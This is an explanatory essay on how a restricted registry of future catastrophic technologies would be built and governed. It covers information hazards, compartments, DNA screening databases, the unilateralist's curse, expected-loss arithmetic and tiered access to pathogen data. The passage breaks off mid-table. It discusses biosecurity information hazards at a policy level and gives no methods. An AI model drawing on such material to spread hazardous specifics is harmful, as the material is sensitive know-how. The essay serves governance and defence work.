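# Restricted registries of future catastrophic technologies: how they would be built, read, checked and governed

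## What a restricted registry of future hazards would be

A restricted registry of future hazards is a catalogue of technologies that could cause mass harm, open only to approved readers under stated rules. It would include technologies that already exist and ones that nobody has made yet but a competent researcher can foresee. Biologists, philosophers and security researchers have proposed parts of such a registry, mostly for dangerous findings in the life sciences, but there is no public record of anyone building a general one. The limited evidence about how one would work comes from institutions that do a similar job for a narrower kind of secret.

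### Terms

A small registry might be a health ministry's locked file on diseases that nobody has yet engineered. Only named epidemiologists and vaccine developers could open it. Each entry describes a hazard, how it could arise, its warning signs and its countermeasures. For example, the entry for an engineered wheat disease would cover the damage to expect, the advances that would make the disease possible to engineer, the signs an inspector should look for in a field, and the resistant varieties worth breeding now.

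A registry of future hazards would be restricted because its contents are information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, for example, is a data hazard. An idea hazard needs no such detail, since the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out a potent possibility that is already in the open literature. Deleting the laboratory detail from a registry entry would deal with the data hazard but leave the idea hazard. Even a list compiled entirely from published papers would be an attention hazard, because the compilers' selection would draw attention to the possibilities on it.

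Need-to-know is the rule that readers see only what a defined task requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A breeder working on resistant wheat can read the wheat entry, but a minister who has no use for the details cannot. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about secrecy among people who work on biological catastrophe, cites the UK Ministry of Defence as an organisation that uses this rule. A compartment applies the rule to a whole part of the registry, which has its own list of readers and is closed to readers of the other parts, so people who can open the crop-disease compartment cannot open the one on cyberweapons.

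### Why write the list at all

The case for recording dangers that do not exist yet begins with how little warning a new technology may give. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford, notes that the bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt. No one can estimate risks of this kind from historical frequencies or safely learn about them by trial and error. The brief therefore recommends that governments include them in horizon-scanning projects and risk registers, and open a contact point where scientists can report safety concerns anonymously.

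A risk register can get by with headings as broad as "engineered pandemic". The people who have to do something about the risk need more than a heading, and they need it for different purposes:

- A research funder wants to know which hazards have no countermeasure, so as to pay for work on those.
- Whoever prepares defences wants lead time, since a vaccine or a detector can take longer to develop than the threat.
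- A company that sells DNA, chemicals or equipment can refuse a dangerous order only if somebody has told it, or its software, what to refuse.
- Ministers have to decide whether an expensive precaution is worth the money.

Vagueness does the most harm in the last of these. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* gives the example of powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, which at $500 each would cost about $40 billion and last about five years on the shelf. Nobody will spend that much on the basis of a heading alone. Advocates have to explain which novel pathogens would defeat ordinary masks, and that explanation is itself hazardous.

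Some of this knowledge exists even without a registry. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), a paper on what AI systems might reveal about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refers to leading biologists with "private security concerns" and to threats known only privately. A registry would put what a few people know about such hazards into a file. Others could then check it, and it would remain available after its author retired, but someone could also steal it.

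A registry can help only with hazards that somebody has thought of, though a complacent reader could mistake it for a full inventory. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI may compress decades of technical progress into a few years, and the dangers they expect include destructive technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated.

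### Why publishing it could help an attacker

Somebody who wants to do great harm has countless ways to attempt it and, as Bostrom observes, faces a vast search for the one most likely to work. A published list of the most potent ways would spare them much of that search. The better defenders are at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions would be to an adversary.

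At least one would-be attacker has read scientific literature for ideas. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the attack it had planned. The case is decent evidence that open literature can prompt an attacker to start a weapons programme, but weaker evidence that it can help one complete an attack.

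*Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) concludes that as few people as possible should have access to techniques that can kill large numbers of people. It builds on what the security writer Bruce Schneier called technique propagation, in which a trick that is only a nuisance when a few specialists can perform it becomes a serious problem once somebody packages it so that anyone can. A carelessly written registry would package dangerous techniques in the same way.

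Concealment can also backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. By the same reasoning, an adversary could take the existence of a registry, or the name of any compartment in it, as a sign that the ideas inside are valuable. Silence also hinders defenders. One of the specialists in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews on information hazards in biosecurity, holds that people have to talk about these threats, but without recipes or very specific ideas. A registry is an attempt to move the specific discussion to a restricted setting.

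### Where the idea comes from

The nearest thing to a general proposal comes from two American microbiologists, Imperiale and Relman, in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (2017). Under a 1985 presidential directive, the United States can either publish the results of fundamental research without restriction or classify them. Imperiale and Relman think classification is unworkable for findings from open, international laboratories, and they want something in between. A group of scientists, policy and security specialists, and members of the public would judge which findings to control. Scientific societies might hold the material, since people might mistrust a government custodian, particularly abroad. Officials responsible for health and security could apply to read it, as could scientists whose work could reduce the risk or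 increase the benefit.

The paper concedes that absolute control is not feasible, but argues that slowing a malicious reader down is still worthwhile. This modest aim is probably the right one. But the scheme covers only results that experiments have already produced in one branch of science, and the paper calls for further thought and consultation on how control would work.

A team rebuilt horsepox, a possibly extinct relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from mail-order DNA for around $100,000 and published the method. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took this incident as his starting point in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), which makes two suggestions relevant to a registry.

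One is confidential peer review before an experiment instead of after it. Esvelt argues that if other experts had seen the horsepox plan, they could have proposed building a similar virus with no especially deadly relative, or reporting the vaccine results without mentioning how the virus was made. Reviewers would see plans for the most hazardous work in confidence, while researchers in fields that need less secrecy, such as gene drives (engineered traits that spread through wild populations), would publish their plans for anyone to criticise. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, an article published the same day, instead calls for much more transparency in the review of experiments that could raise pandemic risk. The two positions overlap, but they differ on the cases a registry would contain.

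Esvelt also proposed checking virtually all orders for synthetic DNA against a private, encrypted database of hazardous sequences. Screening was voluntary in 2018, and about a fifth of the market went unscreened. An international team of experts would add sequences to the database, each without knowing what the others had added. In the MIT News interview *Taming “information hazards” in synthetic biology research*, Esvelt said that the database must be "useless if stolen". An expert who thought of a very dangerous sequence could add it, possibly with the agreement of just one other authorised person. Suppliers would then refuse to make that exact sequence, and hardly anyone would have learned what it was.

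Esvelt's database is a closed list of hazards, including ones that do not exist yet. It works because a computer can compare the sequence in an order with those on the list and return a yes or a no. Few other hazards come in a form that a computer can match against an order, and a yes or a no is of little use to someone designing a vaccine or setting a budget. A registry has to explain its hazards as the database does not, so it needs human readers and has all the problems that come with giving people access.

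Later proposals cover other parts of such a registry. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* suggests that biologists train language models, each to recognise one privately known threat, and run them over transcripts of tests on new AI systems. A match would alert the developer. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* raises the possibility of sharing some safety-relevant research only among a small set of trusted organisations. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* suggests a gated online forum and a hotline for people unsure whether what they know is hazardous. Atanda and colleagues reviewed the literature, concluded that it does not prescribe when and how to disclose hazardous findings, and wrote a procedure for RAND's own projects. Nobody seems to have published a full design for a closed catalogue spanning different technologies,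 though a government could have a classified one with no public record.

### Four working relatives

Security researchers and intelligence agencies keep records of software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed, and they must decide whom to tell and when. The US government uses a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Independent researchers commonly give the maker a deadline to fix the flaw before they publish it.

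Companies that make DNA to order check each request against lists of dangerous sequences, and investigate or refuse orders that match. Some screening systems, such as SecureDNA, use cryptography so that the check does not expose the list.

Governments also write classified assessments of what hostile states, terrorists or new technologies could do. Readers need a security clearance and a reason to see each document. This practice has the longest record of vetting, leaks and excessive secrecy.

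Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare relevant activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and give its inspectors access to facility records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends this as a precedent for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does comparable work on nuclear material, and both bodies hold sensitive information on behalf of many governments.

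None of the four closely resembles a registry of future hazards. A software flaw usually has an owner who can repair it, which ends most of the need for secrecy, but a future weapon may have no owner and no repair. Inspectors deal mostly with plants and materials that already exist. The four are better guides to handling secrets than to forecasting hazards.

### An invented example

Suppose a registry has 200 entries and 150 readers. Its managers can run it as one pool, in which every reader may open every entry, or split it into ten compartments of 20 entries and 15 readers each, in which readers may open only the entries in their own compartment.

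If all 150 readers can open all 200 entries, there are 150 × 200 = 30,000 pairs of a reader and an entry they can open. Dividing the registry into 10 compartments, each with 15 readers and 20 entries, reduces this to 10 × 15 × 20 = 3,000. A disloyal reader could then leak 20 entries instead of 200, and only 15 people could leak any given entry instead of 150.

Compartments also make it harder to analyze the entries together. Two hundred entries form 19,900 pairs, but only 1,900 of those pairs fall within a single compartment. No reader can compare the other 18,000, about 90% of the total. If two entries describe the same hazard under different names, or two mild hazards combine into something much worse, probably no one will notice. Sorting entries by subject would help, since related entries would tend to share a compartment, but the worst surprises may well come from combinations across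 subjects.

### The decisions a registry has to make

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a short procedure for withholding a single piece of research. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert signs a form covering who could misuse the material and how, how plausible and how large the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. Outsiders can challenge the result. A standing registry faces those questions and several more, roughly in this order:

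1. Whether to record a hazard at all, and whether to restrict the record. Leaving it unwritten is a real option.
2. How to grade it. Most schemes use tiered access, which means sorting material by danger and asking more of readers at each higher level. The usual failure is over-classification: restricting what does not need it, or restricting it more tightly or for longer than necessary.
3. How to split it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that experts break broad topics into small components and control each separately, and admits that some harmful applications may not come apart so neatly.
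4. Whom to admit, for which task, and for how long.
5. How to check an entry when only 15 people may read it and some of them wrote it.
6. How to limit leaks, above all from insiders, meaning people with authorised access who leak, steal or misuse the material.
7. When to release an entry. Secrecy loses its point after rediscovery, when someone outside finds the same hazard independently. An embargo, which is secrecy that ends on a set date or event, is one way to plan for that.
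8. Who should be the custodian, the body that stores the registry and carries out decisions on access.
9. Who has the right to make these decisions for everybody else. This comes last because it is the hardest to answer, although in practice somebody will have assumed an answer before writing the first entry.

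## Deciding whether to record a hazard and whether to restrict it

Someone who thinks of a new way to cause mass harm can publish it, record it where only approved readers will see it, or write nothing down. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, mention stories of researchers who chose silence, throwing out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result and never publishing it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, think it plausible that some other scientists doing similar experiments kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's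 atomic bomb project.

### A simple model of the loss

A rough formula helps to compare the options:

Expected loss = H × a × (1 − d)

H is the harm a successful attack would do, a is the chance that an attacker obtains the idea and uses it, and d is the chance that defences are ready in time. Here are some invented numbers for one hazard:

| Option | a | d | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 2% | 60% | 0.8% of H |
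| Record under restriction | 1% | 20% | 0.8% of H |
| Write nothing | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% of H |

Publishing an idea gives it to the most attackers and also to the most people who could work on a defence. Restricting it keeps it from most people in both groups. If nobody writes it down, an attacker may still think of it, and nobody will have prepared a defence.

Silence comes out slightly ahead, but nobody could estimate these chances precisely enough for the gap to mean anything. Small changes reverse the order:

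- If the 15 readers of the hazard's compartment make good use of the entry, and d under restriction rises from 20% to 35%, the loss falls to 0.65% and restriction is best.
- If publication attracts enough work to raise d from 60% to 70%, the loss falls to 0.6% and publication is best.
- If a leak becomes more likely, and a under restriction rises from 1% to 1.5%, the loss is 1.2% and restriction is clearly the worst choice.

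The 1% for restriction already includes a guess about leaks. If a leaked entry helps attackers as much as a published one, then a is 0.7% plus 1.3% times the chance of a leak, so 1% implies a leak chance of about 23%. If the custodian could cut that to 10%, the loss would be about 0.66% and restriction would be better than silence, even with defences no better than before.

Rediscovery matters at least as much. If an honest outsider finds the same hazard and publishes it before defenders make further progress, a is 2% whatever the original researcher chose. The loss is 1.6% of H if a registry's readers had a head start, and 2% if nobody did. Once the chance of such a rediscovery passes about 8%, silence is worse than publishing. Above 20%, it is also worse than restriction. Researchers have measured rediscovery rates for software flaws, but they can only guess at the rates for weapons that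 nobody has built.

The formula is most useful for showing what each option has to achieve. In the example, publishing doubles a compared with restriction, so it has to halve the chance that defences come too late. Restriction, in turn, has to lead to a smaller loss than not recording the hazard at all. If readers do nothing with an entry, d stays at zero, the loss is 1% of H, and recording the hazard has made matters worse. The custodian should therefore be able to name a reader and something that reader will do before recording anything.

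The formula omits a good deal, including the ordinary benefits of open science and the possibility that attackers will read about a defence and plan around it. It also does not account for the irreversibility of publication, since a custodian can release a restricted entry later but nobody can recall it after that. This is a good reason to restrict first when the two options look about equal.

### Who gains more from publication

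*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. It focuses on AI research, but most of its factors apply to any field and can be read as a list of what raises or lowers a and d.

Publication adds little risk if attackers would have found the idea themselves or learned it from one another, or if they could not use it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but too little to discover it. A ready-made tool extends the zone to people with hardly any skill, and an insight that only a handful of scientists could have reached extends it to very capable teams. Removing the methods from an entry therefore protects against amateurs, but much less against a well-funded laboratory that was missing only the idea.

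The number and sophistication of attackers matter too. Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders can share easily discovered hazards widely if they face a few sophisticated adversaries, who probably know about them already. Publicising even an obvious idea is risky when there are many unsophisticated adversaries, because many of them would never have thought of it.

Scientists often defend publication by saying that somebody else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. This conflicts with the model above, in which likely publication by an outsider is a strong reason to publish. A lone researcher has to take the outsider's behaviour as given, but if everyone in a field reasons that way, they all publish and the expectation comes true. A custodian who decides for many researchers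 can influence whether the others publish, and so has less excuse for treating their behaviour as fixed.

The benefit of publication to defenders depends on whether a remedy exists, how many more people would look for one, and how hard it is to put in place. All three factors favor publishing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know about them.

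Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with fields where a remedy is slow, expensive or impossible. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. When a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, building owners could fully fix it only by giving up master keys, one building at a time. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Social habits may be the hardest to change. Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, and a company cannot easily train its staff to stop trusting voices they know.

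Even in software, defenders have less time than they did in 2020. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time from a patch to the first attack as 63 days in 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that in 2025 attacks began, on average, seven days before there was a patch. This strengthens the case for warning people before a patch exists, because attackers who are already using a flaw learn nothing from its publication, while the people at risk could at least switch the product off. But the average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so it is not evidence that attackers know most flaws in advance.

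### A future hazard that scientists published

Mirror bacteria are the best recent example of this choice for a hazard that does not exist yet. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, and they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. *The Doomsday Organism*, an article in the magazine Noema, describes how worried scientists first discussed the danger mostly in small private meetings and later briefed others under embargo. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, with a 300-page technical report. The research institute JCVI estimated that nobody would be able to make such bacteria for at least a decade.

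In the model's terms, publishing the warning about mirror bacteria carried little risk. Making the bacteria would take many skilled people, a large budget and years of work, so an attacker could do little with the warning in the near term. Publication was also the main defence, because well-meaning laboratories were working towards mirror life and could hardly decide to stop without knowing why they should. A warning restricted to fifteen approved readers could not have informed all of them, and a registry is a poor tool whenever a whole profession has to change course.

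The warning did not automatically lead to defences, though. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint was not enough and that governments needed to make durable policy. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that, some 19 months after the warning, few people outside specialist circles knew about the problem and governments had yet to set out a policy response. This is probably relevant to anyone who puts d at 60% for a published hazard.

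### Judging a particular finding

Lewis and colleagues offer three rules for dangerous findings in biology:

1. Try to predict which work will produce hazardous information before anybody does it.
2. Work out how, and how much, the information would help both good and bad actors.
3. Disclose it in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage compared with good ones.

The bird flu dispute of 2011 shows the harm of deciding late. The virologist Ron Fouchier had made a lethal strain of bird flu contagious between mammals in a laboratory, and another team had reached a similar result. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing the papers. By then Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta, and the public argument drew more attention to it. Lewis and colleagues warn that attackers can learn from a loud dispute which approaches experts fear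 most.

One way to judge how much a finding would help an attacker is to compare a weapon to a puzzle with several missing pieces. A finding is less dangerous while many other pieces are missing, and the most dangerous piece is the one hardest to discover. That piece could be an experimental result, but it could also be practical know-how or an innovation with many other uses.

Lewis and colleagues apply this to an Australian experiment of 2001, in which researchers altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. People worried that somebody could do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Defenders of publication said that another team might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger, and some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues would still require strong reasons for disclosure here, because the worst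 case is a threat to civilisation and the experiment supplied a large part of the knowledge needed to cause it.

In their other case, the mistake was too much caution. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment was available. This left fewer laboratories able to develop one. When other laboratories did receive the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims, including the one about antitoxins. The restriction had therefore also delayed the discovery that the hazard was smaller than it seemed.

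This fits poorly with another of their suggestions, that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for more caution. With the toxin, caution prolonged the uncertainty. One of the specialists 80,000 Hours interviewed similarly complained that secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others. The answer is probably to restrict an uncertain entry but quickly share it with a few independent laboratories.

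Some findings are dangerous both to publish and to restrict. Health agencies could use the bird flu results to spot dangerous mutations in wild strains, so secrecy would have made it harder to watch for a natural pandemic, but publication could have helped somebody cause a deliberate one. The rules identify this dilemma but don't resolve it. They also don't specify who should apply them, which matters a great deal once several people have the same idea.

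### Why separate decisions end in publication

Suppose ten research groups have each discovered the same hazard. Publishing it would do more harm than good, and each group wants only what is best for everyone, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their errors are independent, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten keep quiet and a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

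When several agents can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one decides for the rest, even if none of them is selfish or reckless. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N agents has an independent chance p of wrongly judging the action to be good, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten groups that each have a 10% chance of error, that is about 65%. If the groups all relied on the same risk assessment, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure would be closer to 10%. Real groups presumably fall somewhere in between.

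Until the late 1970s, it is thought, only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was driving the Cold War. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the rebuilding of horsepox was a similar case. Disclosure can look reasonable to the person considering it. One specialist in the 80,000 Hours interviews, who had studied the horsepox case, decided to publicise the risk because they thought the threat was getting too little attention and governments could do something about it.

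The groups could correct for the curse by talking to each other, but they may not know who the others are, and discussing an information hazard spreads it. A group can also correct for the curse alone, by asking why nobody else who had the idea has published it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates that the value of acting is above zero, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The standard deviation here measures how far such estimates typically are from the true value.

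### What a shared registry would change

A registry lets the ten groups raise the question in confidence. Suppose its custodian is wrong 10% of the time, as each group is. If all ten leave the decision to the custodian, the chance of a wrongful release drops from 65% to 10%.

Suppose instead that a hazard ought to be public, and each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly keeping it secret. If the groups decide separately, it stays hidden only if all ten make the same mistake, which has a one in ten billion chance if their errors are independent. If the custodian decides, that chance is 10%. The registry therefore largely removes the curse but makes wrongful secrecy far more likely.

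Letting only one person decide would lift the unilateralist's curse, but nothing would protect the group from that person's mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person in the group may decide. A sole custodian is in much the same position, and a bias would affect all 200 entries in the invented registry. One of 80,000 Hours' specialists describes the failure to expect, though this is a single anonymous opinion. The specialist says that a few people in biosecurity have gained a great deal of power by holding secrets, and that their error rate on matters outsiders can check is too high to justify such trust.

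If five independent reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time, whether the error is releasing an entry or withholding it. If each of the five could veto release, wrongful releases would almost disappear, but the reviewers would block 41% of the releases that ought to go ahead. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A veto makes sense only for entries where a wrongful release would be far worse than a wrongful delay. Under either rule, five reviewers from the same agency with the same training may make the same mistakes and so be little better than one.

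How well joint decisions prevent wrongful publication also depends on who joins. If three of the ten groups stay outside and decide for themselves, the chance of wrongful publication goes back up to 34%, and some publishers, such as *The Progressive*, would not have joined. The decision to record a hazard needs a second opinion as much as the decision to publish it does, because if any member can add an entry alone, one member can overrule nine who thought it safer to leave the hazard unrecorded.

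Some critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse needs correcting. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a point that Bostrom and colleagues concede, that much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the hopeless state of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from more people acting alone. The objection is strongest where secrecy protects officials from embarrassment, as it did in Ellsberg's case, and much weaker for a workable method of mass killing, because one mistaken release could do more harm than many good releases could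 offset.

The same problem would arise between governments. If ten countries each ran a registry and knew of the same hazard, the one most in favor of publishing it would decide for the other nine.

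## Grading entries by danger

After a custodian records a hazard, someone has to decide how tightly to restrict the entry. A registry with 200 entries will probably have several graders, and an entry's grade should not depend on who graded it.

Vague wording makes it hard to grade entries consistently. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes an October 2024 meeting where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed a new US policy on dangerous pathogen research. The policy, which the government rescinded the next year, relied on undefined words such as "reasonably" and "directly" to set its scope. Participants expected two institutions with the same rules to apply them very differently. One feared that a literal reading would cover routine work with *E. coli*.

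### Five tiers for pathogen data

The most relevant attempt at a clearer rule is Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), a tiered scheme for data about viruses that could be used to train AI models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposed the scheme, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the tiers in more detail. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on both papers, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that some AI developers guess what to leave out because there is no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky.

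In general terms, the tiers are:

| Tier | What the data could teach an AI model | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users, whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits that matter for epidemics in animals, such as which species a virus infects | Users who have proved their identity |
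| BDL-3 | Traits that matter for disease in people, such as how easily a virus spreads | Users with approval for a stated purpose |
| BDL-4 | Changes that would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who have passed screening in advance |

In the top two tiers, the data would also stay inside trusted research environments, secure computer systems where researchers run their code without taking the data away.

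The grade depends on what the data would enable a model to do, so data on one virus can fall into several tiers. Its genetic sequence alone might be BDL-1, while measurements of how its mutations affect its spread would be BDL-3 or higher. A registry could similarly grade each entry by what it would newly enable a reader to do.

Bloomfield and colleagues say the vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview, Pannu called 99% "a pretty good guess" for that share but said there were no numbers behind it. She thought the top two tiers would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories, or fewer. The 99% figure is believable, since most biology has nothing to do with viruses, but it is a poor measure of the burden on researchers. BDL-1 includes sequences from every virus that infects complex organisms, and that could be most of what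 an ordinary virologist works with.

More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed a call for controls on data access, though not these tiers. The scheme would apply only to new data. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still describes it as a proposal.

### Do the tiers match the danger?

The scheme assumes that an AI model cannot do much with viruses if its developers withhold the relevant data. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two models as evidence. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, trained one version with viral proteins and one without, and the second did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), but its developers left out viruses that infect complex organisms. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, told The Cognitive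 Revolution that the model's performance on the excluded viruses was "effectively random". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran the comparison properly on another family of protein models, at five sizes. One test was predicting the effects of mutations, which models do better as they get bigger. With increasing size, models trained without viral data improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on all other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and for some other families there was hardly any. Further training on the withheld data restored the lost ability, which suggests that leaving data out of a model achieves little while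 the data remain public.

All three tests removed viral data wholesale, so they support the boundary between BDL-0 and the rest much better than the order of the upper tiers. That order rests on the assumption that data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour are more dangerous than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and that the scheme would need revision if this worked broadly. They describe the tiers as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

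### The COVID-19 question

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, applies the tiers to early 2020, when laboratories around the world were studying how mutations in the new virus's spike protein changed its behaviour. The scheme might have put much of that work in BDL-3 or BDL-4.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem, and under their rule policymakers would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. The post's objection is that this could come too late. A scientist published the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were choosing candidates well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. To release the data in time, an expert panel would have had to call the outbreak significant before anyone knew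 how far it would spread, and the panel might not have met by then.

Access to the genome would probably have been delayed only slightly, because BDL-1 data would have required little more than an account. Researchers with approval for the higher tiers could also have carried on. People who had never needed approval before would have been held up, and a new disease brings many of them into the field.

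The rule also has a gap that the post does not mention. Read literally, the exception covers data on the virus causing the outbreak but leaves data on its older relatives restricted. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that designing the vaccine was quick because earlier research on the original SARS virus had shown that the spike protein was important. If the scheme had existed when scientists did that research, access to some of the most useful results might still have required approval.

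A custodian could deal with both problems by specifying in advance what would trigger access. For example, if a named health agency reported an unexplained cluster of cases, every public health laboratory might immediately get access to the relevant entries and those on related hazards. The panel could then take its time deciding on full publication, which nobody can reverse.

### Written guide or case-by-case judgement

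Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policy for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but they use the same phrase in their own definitions of all four restricted tiers. Their remedy is an independent board that would turn the definitions into objective rules, specifying the virus families, kinds of data and quantities that belong in each tier. Researchers would grade their own data before collecting them, a committee would check the grade by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

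The result would be a written classification guide, which lists kinds of information and the grade for each. Its main advantage is consistency. Suppose two graders sort the invented registry's 200 entries into open and restricted, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 36 entries. If a guide raises their accuracy to 97%, they will disagree on about 12. A custodian can run this test by having two people grade the same entries separately, and each disagreement shows where the guide needs another line. The test can't show that the grades are correct, however, because two graders using the same bad guide can make the same mistakes.

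A guide also covers only what its writers thought of. One participant told Gillum and colleagues that a list of agents would help, but that anything outside it would then be "automatically okay". This is a serious weakness for a registry of future hazards, because the most important entries may be unlike anything on the list. Participants also wanted real cases to learn from, but a custodian could show those only to approved graders and would have to invent examples for everyone else.

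Atanda and colleagues keep the judgement but give it a structure. Under their procedure for RAND's own projects, the project leader answers 26 questions on two forms, which should take about an hour and a half altogether. Some answers are scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. Each likelihood score stands for a range of probabilities, adapted from a standard that US intelligence agencies use. (One of Gillum and colleagues' participants had asked for something similar.) A grid then converts the two scores into a risk group, and each group has a recommended action:

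- **Low:** proceed as normal.
- **Intermediate:** do the research and publish the results, but leave out hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive datasets.
- **High:** do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them.
- **Critical:** do not do the research.

Managers make the final decision and can consult a panel of experts in difficult cases. The team repeats the assessment when the project ends, in case it has produced an unexpected hazard.

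The grid works badly for rare disasters, as Atanda and colleagues acknowledge. It gives a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same likelihood score. For an attack that would kill ten million people, those chances imply 1,000 and 100,000 expected deaths, yet both could fall into the intermediate group, for which the advice is to publish most of the results. Atanda and colleagues recommend extra care and direct calculation for such cases. Almost every entry in a registry of future catastrophes would be such a case, so a custodian could use the questions but should not rely on the grid.

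A sensible compromise is to grade familiar kinds of entry with a written guide and send any entry the guide does not clearly cover to a panel, restricting it until the panel decides. The panel's decisions can then be added to the guide.

### Grading field by field

RAND's intermediate group separates results from methods. A registry can go further and grade every field of an entry separately. The entry on an engineered wheat disease might look like this:

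| Field | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the hazard | Open | Breeders and funders cannot prepare for something they have never heard of |
| Expected damage | Open | Ministers need it to set a budget |
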